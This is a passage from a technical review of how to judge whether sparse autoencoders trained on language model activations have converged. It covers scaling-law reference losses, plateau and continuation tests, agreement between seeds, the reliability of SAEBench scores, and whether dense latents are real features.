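The target for loss recovered is too easy in the residual stream, where even the 768-latent autoencoder on GPT-2 Small meets it, but it can be far too strict at Gemma-7B's attention outputs. The target for explained variance is also too easy in some cases and too strict in others. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports 99.15% explained variance at layer 0, with only about 12 latents active per token. For GPT-4, the scaling law of Gao and colleagues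 implies that no autoencoder with 32 or even 128 active latents would reach 90%, regardless of its width or training time.

### The loss to expect at convergence

A better reference point is the converged loss of the same design at the same layer, width and sparsity. In 2024 Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each of two series of runs, L(C) for the lowest error at a given amount of computation and L(N) for the error at convergence. The best learning rate for L(N) was about four times smaller than for L(C). A run on the L(C) curve can make good use of limited computation but end while its loss is still falling, so matching that curve is not evidence of convergence.

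For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, their fit to the normalised error at convergence, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the width grows, and the last term is a floor that extra width doesn't remove. Some values from the formula:

| Active latents | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Floor |
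|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

By this standard, an explained variance of only 0.58 is normal for a converged autoencoder with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$. The formula can also express a shortfall as an equivalent number of latents. If that autoencoder had an error of 0.46 instead of 0.42, it would reconstruct about as well as a converged one with 46,000 latents.

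These constants apply to one layer of GPT-4, to inputs rescaled to length one, and to values of $k$ well below the dimension of the activation vector, and they must be refitted for other models. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted an extended version of the formula to TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The extra terms describe the error when one keeps only some of the latents. The fitted floor at $k = 32$ is 0.08, less than half of GPT-4's, though three widths spanning a factor of four can't locate a floor very precisely.

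Zaher and colleagues made the newest and broadest fits, treating each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B separately. They estimated the width exponent, the power at which error falls as width grows. With 50 active latents, the exponent five-sixths of the way through each model was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. It was lower in the middle and final layers. If we ignore the floor, an autoencoder eight times as wide has 31% less error with an exponent of 0.181, but only 19% less with an exponent of 0.10. Extra width can therefore reduce error by quite different amounts in two layers, even when training is the same.

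Zaher and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the activation data. In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of how strongly that shape curves predicted the exponents of held-out layers with an $R^2$ of 0.87. In the real models, curvature is correlated with the number of dimensions in which the data vary locally, so they also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial data sets that varied the two independently. In these data sets, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. This makes it plausible that some layers are inherently harder to reconstruct.

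Their curves still don't give the loss at convergence. The token budgets of the Gemma autoencoders varied with width, and most layers had only two widths in common, which is too few to tell a floor from a slow decline. A researcher who wants a reference point usually has to train at least three narrower autoencoders at the same layer and sparsity until their losses settle, then extrapolate from those. If some of the runs have not converged, the fit will be wrong, and the error is hard to notice. In Bussmann and Leask's results, doubling the width from 24,576 to 49,152 lowered the squared error by 9%, but the next doubling lowered it by only 5%. Either a floor or too short a training run for the widest autoencoder could cause this slowdown.

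A lower loss at a larger width may not mean more features, either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses features that occupy a multi-dimensional shape, such as a sphere, which an autoencoder can cover with many latents. If adding latents to one shape reduces its error quickly enough, relative to how rare the remaining features are, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. Otherwise, most new latents go to shapes that the autoencoder already covers, and the loss still falls.

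### A plateau test and its pitfalls

Without a reference loss, the remaining option is to check whether the loss has stopped falling. A simple test is to compare normalised error on a fixed held-out sample between two checkpoints, the second trained on twice as many tokens as the first.

The doubling matters because losses often fall as a power of training length. Suppose the loss is 0.100 above its final value at 100 million tokens, and this excess falls with the square root of the token count. At 500 million tokens the excess is 0.045. Training for another 10 million tokens lowers it by 0.0004, which looks flat on a plot, but doubling to 1 billion tokens lowers it by 0.013.

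Documents differ from one another far more than neighbouring checkpoints do, so the comparison should use the same documents at both checkpoints and take the difference for each document. If the differences across 400 documents have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of their mean is 0.001. A measured fall of 0.0005 is then consistent with no fall at all, but the 95% interval extends to a fall of about 0.0025. This upper limit should lie below a tolerance chosen in advance, because if "no significant change" were enough, any run would pass on a small enough sample.

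Short runs also make a plateau hard to see. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that their loss curves flattened after just over one billion tokens. By their step counts and batch size, their larger runs lasted about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tokens, so the flat part covered less than one doubling of the token count. They also found that resampling, which reinitialises the weights of rarely active latents, raised both L0 and loss recovered. A checkpoint can therefore score better just because more latents are active, so the test should compare checkpoints with similar L0.

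At a constant learning rate, the random choice of batches keeps the weights moving around the minimum, so the loss settles slightly above its minimum value. For plain gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic loss, with a small learning rate $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the gap is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. Lowering the rate shrinks the gap in proportion. The loss can therefore drop after an apparent plateau as soon as learning-rate decay begins, even if the autoencoder isn't learning new directions.

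It is unclear how large this drop usually is for sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the number of tokens needed to converge. But they also averaged the weights over recent steps, which probably removes much of the same jitter.

Learning rate decay can also create a false plateau, because the weights stop changing as the rate approaches zero and the curve flattens whether or not the autoencoder has finished learning. The test should therefore be done while the learning rate is constant. An alternative that takes more compute is to compare the final losses of two complete runs, one trained on twice as many tokens as the other and each with its own decay.

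Even when the loss has really plateaued, the latents may still be changing. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes runs whose loss settled by epoch 20 but whose decoder directions kept becoming more similar across seeds for over 1,000 epochs.

### Comparing the errors with random errors of equal size

Two autoencoders with the same squared error can change a model's predictions by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small. He replaced each activation vector with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. He then repeated the measurement with a vector that was equally far from the original but in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions several times as much as the random errors did, and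 Gurnee called the autoencoder's errors pathological. If he was right, lowering the squared error further might not make the reconstructions more faithful to the model.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a fairer comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model responds more strongly to changes in the high-variance directions. A uniformly random direction mostly misses these. They instead used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and separately the difference between two real activations. They left the activation being tested out of these differences because subtracting it has a strong effect of its own.

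On about two million tokens, they confirmed Gurnee's gap for evenly chosen directions. The gap mostly disappeared with more realistic directions, though the result varied considerably between layers. A large gap in the original test is therefore weak evidence of a badly trained autoencoder. If the revised test shows no gap, the errors still do about as much damage as an ordinary difference of the same length between activations.

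The same study included end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. They generally had large squared errors but low KL divergence, so a cut-off on squared error would reject them for an error they were not trained to reduce.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found structure in the errors. A linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger autoencoders performed badly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. A good average reconstruction score can therefore hide kinds of text that the autoencoder consistently reconstructs badly.

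### Rejecting a run is easier than certifying one

Poor reconstruction is a good reason to reject a run if the comparison is like for like. Suppose converged autoencoders of the same design, width and L0 have an error of 0.42 at a given layer, and a new one has 0.60. The new autoencoder has either not converged or converged to a much worse solution, so its densities and latent counts cannot safely be read as properties of the model. Before rejecting it, the researcher should check the evaluation code, since wrong input scaling or a missing threshold can give a good autoencoder the same error.

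Very different sets of latents can rebuild the same vectors, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and still have no interesting structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights often reconstruct about as well as those fitted to trained ones.

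Minimising the loss can even produce the wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that when L0 is too low, an autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing features that tend to occur together. Choosing the autoencoder with the lower error could therefore rule out one that keeps those features separate.

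## What early checkpoints have and have not learned

In published runs, an autoencoder gets close to its final L0 and reconstruction error long before its decoder directions stop changing, and agreement between seeds can keep rising even longer. An early checkpoint can therefore give a fair estimate of the final loss even though most of its latents have not settled.

### Good reconstruction from nearly random directions

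Korznikov and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. The first 5% of training covered 25 million tokens, or about 6,100 steps at their batch size. Explained variance was 0.80 at that point, 0.82 after 10% and 0.86 at the end. After 10% of training, the cosines between the decoder directions and their random starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

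By the doubling test from the previous section, the loss was still falling at the 5% mark, where Korznikov and colleagues describe it as having plateaued. The unexplained share fell from 0.20 to 0.18 between 25 and 50 million tokens, a tenth of the error, and ended at 0.14. The curve looks flat because most of the improvement came in the first few thousand steps.

A cosine of 0.8 between a latent's current and initial directions corresponds to a turn of 37 degrees. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent at 0.8 still points mostly along its random initial direction. That direction accounts for 64% of its squared length, and training added the other 36%.

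This limits how well two runs can agree. Suppose two runs with different seeds have each turned a latent 37 degrees towards the same feature. The two starting directions are almost perpendicular to each other and to the feature, so only the learned parts overlap, and the cosine between the latents is about 0.36. In general, the cosine between the two latents is about $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is each latent's cosine with its own starting direction. It passes the usual cut-off of 0.7 only when $c$ falls to about 0.55, a turn of 57 degrees. At the 10% mark, most latents in this run could not have matched a counterpart from another seed, even if both runs were converging to exactly the same features.

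### Lazy training or slow training

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is a case of lazy training, in which a neural network lowers its loss a great deal through very small changes to its weights. Tens of thousands of random directions are enough to rebuild most vectors fairly well if the encoder chooses well among them, so learning better directions may lower the loss only a little further. They report that a JumpReLU autoencoder whose decoder directions were constrained to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values still reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 without the constraint.

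They offer this as a hypothesis and say they have not confirmed the mechanism. The constrained run shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while staying near its start, but not that ordinary autoencoders do. The constrained run finished at about the level the unconstrained run had reached within the first tenth of training, so the unconstrained run's later gains may have needed larger turns. The published cosines can't settle this because they stop at the 10% mark and come from a single run.

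The directions may instead be learning slowly. After 25 million tokens, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 has had only 2,500 activations to learn from. If training stayed lazy to the end, hardly any latents would turn by 57 degrees or match across seeds, even in a long run. But 42% of latents matched in the 8-billion-token runs of Paulo and Belrose, so many directions must have turned a long way, at least in their setting. Their model, design and training budget all differed from those of Korznikov and colleagues, so the 500-million-token run may still have been lazy, or it may have ended while its directions were still turning.

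### Agreement between seeds takes longer

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the widest gap between the two timescales, with the loss settling in 20 epochs and agreement between seeds taking more than 1,000. The autoencoders were trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, rather than from a language model. When the loss settled, the decoder directions of different seeds were no more similar than random ones. With TopK autoencoders, the mean max cosine similarity eventually levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. An epoch is one pass through a fixed data set, so these figures don't translate into a token budget for a language model.

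The same paper checks the result on three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, agreement between seeds had seemed to depend on a threshold in the ratio of the autoencoder's width to the effective number of dimensions in the activations. With enough training the threshold disappeared, and agreement ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for all autoencoders with ratios from 1.3 to 10. A researcher who stopped training earlier could easily have reported the threshold as a property of that layer.

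Similarity between seeds can also be misleadingly high early in training. When the training recipe gave dead latents new weights, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without this step. This may be because both runs draw the new weights from the same badly reconstructed inputs, which makes the new directions alike before either run has learned anything from them. A single reading at epoch 10 would have looked better than the 0.73 that the long runs reached.

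*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gap for runs with little compute and a fixed store of activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised that similarity, but matched latents improved more slowly on measures of whether they respond to the same inputs and have the same effects. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* has an identical abstract, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

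Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest trajectory for a language model trained on fresh text in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the middle of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of $k$, and saved them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both of the other seeds, and unstable if it had no such match in either. They excluded rarely active latents and those with a match in only one other seed. With $k = 64$, 15% of the remaining latents were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. Each batch held 32,768 tokens, so the first checkpoint came after only about 1,500 steps.

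Agreement rose along an S-curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then more slowly. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an apparent plateau between two early checkpoints with similar, low agreement may mean only that the steep part has not begun.

With $k = 256$, agreement was close to zero at every checkpoint, and only 3.4% of all latents were stable at 1 billion tokens. The agreement curve is flat here too, even though the run was not mature. Only about a fifth of its latents were active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens of test text, and only about 16% of those were stable. The problem may be the choice of $k$, which was half the number of dimensions in the activation vector, so training on more tokens might not fix it.

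Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from a single run which latents were stable, using six statistics such as activation density and the closeness of neighbouring decoder directions. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a stable latent above an unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor fitted and tested at 50 million tokens scored 0.937, but the same predictor scored 0.697 on the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens. A predictor fitted to that later checkpoint scored 0.869 on it. The signs of a stable latent in an early checkpoint are therefore a poor guide to stability later in the run.

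More training reduces disagreement between runs but does not eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 autoencoders on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and measured the share of latents that had a counterpart in at most 5% of the other runs. This share fell early and then levelled off, falling only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. Over the same range, the share with a counterpart in at least 95% of runs kept rising, but more and more slowly. It is therefore more useful to check whether the share is still changing than to wait for every latent to become reproducible.

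### Benchmarks that hardly notice the budget

The runs of Ghosh and colleagues on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens are also relevant, but they are complete runs rather than checkpoints of one long run. They therefore show what training on few tokens can achieve, which may be more than a long run has achieved at the same token count. The earlier doubt about how many steps the small runs took also applies here.

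Every autoencoder was scored with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Loss recovered was close to its full-budget value at 25 million tokens and only slightly lower at 5 million. The ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents and the weakest penalty recovered 0.993 of the loss at 5 million tokens and 0.995 at 500 million. These scores use zero ablation, so even a small gap can matter. Judging by the shortfall from 1, the 5-million-token run damaged the model's predictions roughly 40% more than the 500-million-token run, although rounding makes that figure uncertain.

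The other tests mostly showed no steady trend, and smaller budgets sometimes scored higher. These results are weak evidence that small runs are mature, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on several of the tests do not reliably rise with training. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 checkpoints of each and ran the tests on all of them. He also repeated each test five times on one finished autoencoder with different random seeds, to find the smallest score difference that exceeds the noise.

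| Test | What it measures | Ghosh and colleagues, 5M to 500M tokens | Smallest reliable difference (Chanin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a given concept | Broadly flat | 0.035 |
| Feature absorption | Whether other latents take over part of a concept's main latent | Smaller budgets often better | Not tested |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active | Direction depends on width and sparsity | 0.016 |
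| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue | Moderate changes, no steady trend | 0.031 with 10 latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes alone | Almost flat | 0.083 with 50 latents |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute of a subject and spares the rest | No steady trend | 0.004 |
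| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject | Varies the most | Not tested |

The thresholds come from an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, so they are only a rough guide to other runs, and they leave out variation from retraining. Still, they help in interpreting individual results. Sparse probing on the weakest-penalty ReLU autoencoder rose from 0.756 at 5 million tokens to 0.805 at 500 million, which is more than the noise. At the next penalty, the rise from 0.791 to 0.808 was within the noise. A general claim that the training budget doesn't affect probing may therefore miss real improvements in some settings.

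SCR and TPP are noisy, and they can also be higher for less trained autoencoders. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With 10 latents removed, SCR still fell for both of his BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. So the near-constant TPP scores that Ghosh and colleagues found across their token budgets are very weak evidence that 5 million tokens are enough. None of the tests separated Chanin's four autoencoders as cleanly as plain squared error did.

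Automated interpretability has a different weakness, since a high score can evidently come from a choice of training data that makes the autoencoder less faithful to the model's usual activity. Ghosh and colleagues also selected training activations for diversity instead of at random, which raised their average length by 29% at the smallest budget. Reconstruction got worse, but the interpretability score was higher than with random selection in 79% of the comparisons.

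### The same scores from different latents

Ghosh and colleagues then paired the latents of each small run with those of the 500-million-token run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The weaker of their two measures, counterpart agreement, requires only that both pairings choose the same partner. A strict match also needs a cosine of at least 0.7 for both directions. On Gemma-2-2B they found:

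| Design | Tokens | Counterpart agreement | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5M | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25M | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50M | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5M | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 83.5% | 28.9% |

For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, two-thirds of the latents had an agreed partner, but the average cosine between paired decoder directions was 0.454. Partners with this level of similarity can respond to quite different things. In one ReLU pair with a mean cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to words about medicine, especially cancer and research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In another pair, with a mean cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. Ghosh and colleagues picked one pair from each range as an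 illustration, so these examples don't show how often partners differ in meaning.

The examples also suggest that both runs began from the same random weights. Two of the three published pairs have the same index in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely by chance with at least 16,384 latents to choose from. One of these pairs has a mean cosine below 0.2, so its two latents may share little more than a trace of their common starting weights. The shared start probably explains some of the counterpart agreement at small budgets. It is less likely to explain the steep rise in strict matches, since its influence should fade as training changes the latents' directions, but runs with independent seeds might well have agreed less at every budget.

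It is also hard to say how far 28.9% is from the best possible result, because the 500-million-token run is not ground truth for the model's features. Repeating the full run with a new seed would measure how much overlap is achievable. If the two full runs shared only 40% of their latents, the small run's 29% would be most of the achievable overlap, but if they shared 90%, it would be only about a third.

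Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow without limit, a run on a fixed fraction of the data ends with the same directions as the full run. The proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, that their average losses approach the same limit, that training finds the minimum, and that every minimum contains the same latents. The mismatches that Paulo and Belrose found cast doubt on the last assumption. The theorem also gives no rate, so we can't use it to determine whether 5 million tokens or 5 billion would be enough.

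They advise using a small training budget to measure aggregate performance, and explicitly checking reproducibility when studying individual latents. This seems right for reconstruction, and it could save a great deal of computing. The case is weaker for the interventions, because the tests behind it are unreliable. Activation statistics fall between the two purposes. L0 is an aggregate and had nearly settled at 5 million tokens, whereas a count of dense latents depends on particular latents. Dense latents should learn early because they are active often, but none of these results measures how soon their number settles.

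### The continuation test

The most direct way to check whether a statistic has settled is to train the autoencoder further and measure the statistic again. The language model, layer, text source and recipe stay the same, so any change must come from the autoencoder's training. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* applies the same logic to studies that follow a language model through fine-tuning and retrain the autoencoder at each step, starting from the previous autoencoder. The control is a "null step", in which the researcher retrains the first autoencoder with the same recipe on the unchanged language model. Any drift is then due to retraining alone.

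A continuation is only informative if it really does leave everything unchanged, and this is easy to get wrong.

As with the plateau test, the continuation should start from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decay. If only the final weights exist, the researcher can return to the full learning rate, continue training, repeat the decay and compare the resulting autoencoder with the original.

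**Optimiser state.** Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients. Resuming training without them can jolt the weights, which looks like unfinished learning. The penalty weight, the thresholds and any schedule for $k$ also have to resume where they stopped, because restarting a sparsity warm-up would raise L0 even if the autoencoder had converged.

Training should continue until the token count has at least doubled, using fresh text from the same source. Short intervals between checkpoints make a changing direction look stable. If a latent turns steadily by 37 degrees over ten equal intervals, each checkpoint has a cosine of 0.998 with the next.

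Comparing latent directions is simpler between checkpoints of one run than between separate runs. A latent keeps its index as training continues, so the researcher can compute the cosine between its earlier and later directions without first pairing latents, and a coincidental match with another latent can't inflate the result. This doesn't hold for latents that were reset between the checkpoints, so the researcher should count those separately.

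Some movement is only jitter from the random choice of batches. A third checkpoint halfway through the continuation helps to tell jitter from learning. If a direction is jittering around a fixed point, its angle from its final position will be about the same at the start of the continuation as at the midpoint. If it is turning steadily, the angle at the start will be about twice the angle at the midpoint.

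Noise in density estimates comes mainly from the limited size of the test sample. If a latent is active 100 times, its estimated density has a relative standard error of about 10%, or more if its activations cluster in a few documents. A change from 100 to 110 activations is therefore within the noise, but a change from 10,000 to 11,000 is probably real. Using the same test text for both measurements removes part of this noise. Grouping latents by density also helps, because an average over all latents can hide rare ones whose densities are still changing.

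None of these changes has an accepted tolerance, and a sensible one depends on the claim. Suppose a study reports 60 dense latents in one layer and 20 in another. If doubling the training of both autoencoders changes each count by only two or three, undertraining is not a serious objection to the reported difference of 40. If the first count falls to 35, it is a serious objection, even if the loss hardly changed.

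Passing the test shows that more of the same training would change little. The test can't detect a badly chosen $k$ or penalty, and passing it doesn't show that another seed would lead to the same latents. In the $k = 256$ runs of Lim and colleagues, agreement between seeds was very poor and stayed steady from the first checkpoint to the last.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Most of these comparisons are impossible after training unless someone saved the intermediate weights. Storage is rarely a good reason not to save them. The decoder of an autoencoder with 73,728 latents for vectors of 2,304 numbers takes about 0.34 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Ten checkpoints, each at twice the token count of the last, cover a run from 1 million to 512 million tokens.

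| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tokens, steps, learning rate, current penalty or $k$ | Shows whether a schedule could explain a change |
| Normalised error and L0 on fixed held-out text, in evaluation mode | Settles early, so a late change suggests a fault |
| Density of every latent, with the number of test tokens | Allows any cut-off for dense or dead latents to be applied later |
| Cosine of each decoder direction with its start and with its value at half the token count | Separates latents that never moved from latents that have stopped moving |
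| Indices of latents that the recipe has reset | Explains jumps in L0 and in similarity |
| Decoder similarity to a second seed, with the chance level | Shows whether agreement is still rising |
| Correlation between the activations of matched latents | Tests whether similar directions also respond to the same tokens |

The last two rows require a second run, which roughly doubles the training compute. *Aligned Training* (2026) plots decoder similarity between seeds against training progress for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It compares a standard design with one that ties each encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction. The full curves show whether one design reaches a higher final similarity or only rises sooner.

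Activation correlations are worth computing because the decoder directions of two runs can agree before their latents' activations do. Among the stable latents of Lim and colleagues at $k = 64$, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so matching by direction had paired the right latents. A checkpoint with high decoder similarity but low activation correlation would need more training, or a closer look at its encoder, before its latents could be treated as the same as another run's.

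## Telling real always-on features from training artefacts

Well-trained autoencoders also contain dense latents, so a high density doesn't show that training was unfinished. Passing the continuation test also doesn't show that a dense latent describes anything in the model. To find out what dense latents are, researchers have removed directions from the activations, changed the training penalty and intervened on the model.

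### Why sparse training allows dense latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 why a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't prevent dense ones. L0 is the width times the mean density, so the penalty depends only on the mean. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents has an L0 of about 10 whether every latent has a density of 0.01, or ten latents have a density of 0.5 and the other 990 have a density of about 0.005. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training keeps a dense latent whenever it lowers the reconstruction error enough. TopK doesn't prevent dense latents either, because $k$ fixes only the sum of the densities.

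The design affects how many such latents appear. In June 2024 Anthropic compared several autoencoders, including a gated design that decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is:

| Design | L0 | Latents with density above 0.01 | Latents with density above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
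| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Two autoencoder designs can give quite different counts of dense latents even when both have converged. The TopK autoencoder with $k = 20$ had the lowest L0, but at least four times as many latents with a density above 0.01 as the gated and L1 autoencoders. With $k = 100$, Anthropic found dozens of latents with a density above 0.1, most of which seemed uninterpretable, and took this mainly as a reason to train with a lower L0.

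### Removing the dense directions and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens of web text. They then took the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning every vector that one can build from those latents' directions, and removed it from the activations. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span this subspace, the new activation vector is

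$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

They trained a second autoencoder on these vectors. For comparison, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations and trained a third autoencoder on the result. They did all of this at widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

At both widths, the autoencoder trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either of the others. The training recipe was the same, so dense latents at this layer must depend on particular directions in the activations rather than arise from the recipe regardless of the data.

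The experiment is weaker evidence about what those directions contain. Dense latents contribute more than average to reconstruction, as Anthropic noted, so removing them probably eliminates more variance than removing the same number of sparse latents. If dense latents form wherever the variance is large, even those that are meaningless mixtures of sparse features would fail to return. A useful extra control would remove directions with as much variance but no dense latents.

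Sun and colleagues also counted the dense latents during training. In every configuration the count stabilised within about 100,000 steps, so more training did not remove them. That step count is specific to their recipe, since Lim and colleagues trained on as many tokens in only about 30,500 steps. The count can also stay steady while individual latents change, with one becoming dense as another becomes sparse.

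### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. This happens because a latent's value can't be negative, so a single latent can represent only one direction along a line. Suppose the model stores a signal along a direction $u$ whose value $v$ varies around zero. One latent can add $v$ along $u$ when $v$ is positive, and its partner can add $-v$ along $-u$ when $v$ is negative. Together they reconstruct $v\,u$ on every token.

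If $v$ is normally distributed around zero and both latents become active at zero, each has a density of 0.5. If each becomes active only when $v$ is more than one standard deviation from zero on its own side, each has a density of 0.16, and neither is active on 68% of tokens. A signal present on every token can therefore appear as two latents that are each active on about a sixth of tokens.

Sun and colleagues measure this pattern with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the score is

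$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\big].$$

Suppose latent A has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98 with latent B, and cosines of 0.20 and 0.10 with latent C. The products are 0.93 and 0.02, so if no other latent gives a higher product, A's score is 0.93 and B is its partner. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked the signs and found scores that high only when both cosines were close to −1.

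Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those with a density above 0.3. The same trend appeared in TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma.

The score can help to identify an unfinished run. In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents that start from random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a latent's initial score is typically below 0.01. If a supposedly finished autoencoder on the residual stream has many latents with densities above 0.3 and scores near zero, those densities may be left over from initialisation. A high score is weaker evidence, because it shows that training has moved the latent and suggests that the activations vary in both directions along its line, but the model may not use that line for anything.

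Because two paired latents can share one line, 60 dense latents may describe only about 30 lines. In the retraining experiment, the dense latents therefore probably spanned fewer dimensions than the equal number of sparse latents. The comparison autoencoder still learned dense latents despite losing more dimensions, which strengthens the result.

### The same subspace along different axes

Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that some dense latents recurred across their GPT-2 autoencoders. Recurrence is better evidence of a real feature than density, which can result directly from the training settings.

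They also found that latents were easy to explain on average in an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, where the mean density is 0.25. However, a dense latent can get a good explanation score even if no one has learned what it represents. For a latent with a density of 0.9, predicting that it is always active captures every activation and is correct on 90% of tokens.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study by Sun and colleagues, reports that the subspace of the dense latents is robust to the seed but the individual latents are not. This makes sense if the underlying signals are dense. If a model carries ten signals on every token, along perpendicular directions, an autoencoder can rebuild their sum equally well from ten mixtures of them. The sparsity penalty barely favours the original ten, because the latents would be active most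 of the time either way. A direction that mixes all ten equally has a cosine of 0.32 with each, so at the usual cut-off of 0.7 it would count as unmatched even though it lies entirely within the right subspace.

The workshop version also found that dense latents are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector, so some of them may be reconstructing part of the offset that all activation vectors share. Such a latent reflects a real property of the activations, but it carries no information about the text because the offset is the same on every token.

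### Signals that dense latents track

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent using Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google published for its Gemma 2 models. They used the ones with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B and sorted the dense latents with automatic tests. They describe the tests' cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

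| Class | Measurement | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Entropy ("nullspace") | Share of the encoder direction that lies in ten directions with little direct effect on next-token scores | Above 0.2 |
| First letter | Share of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
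| Part of speech | How well the token's status as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine with the direction of greatest variance in the activations | Above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the expected direction | Above 0.75 |

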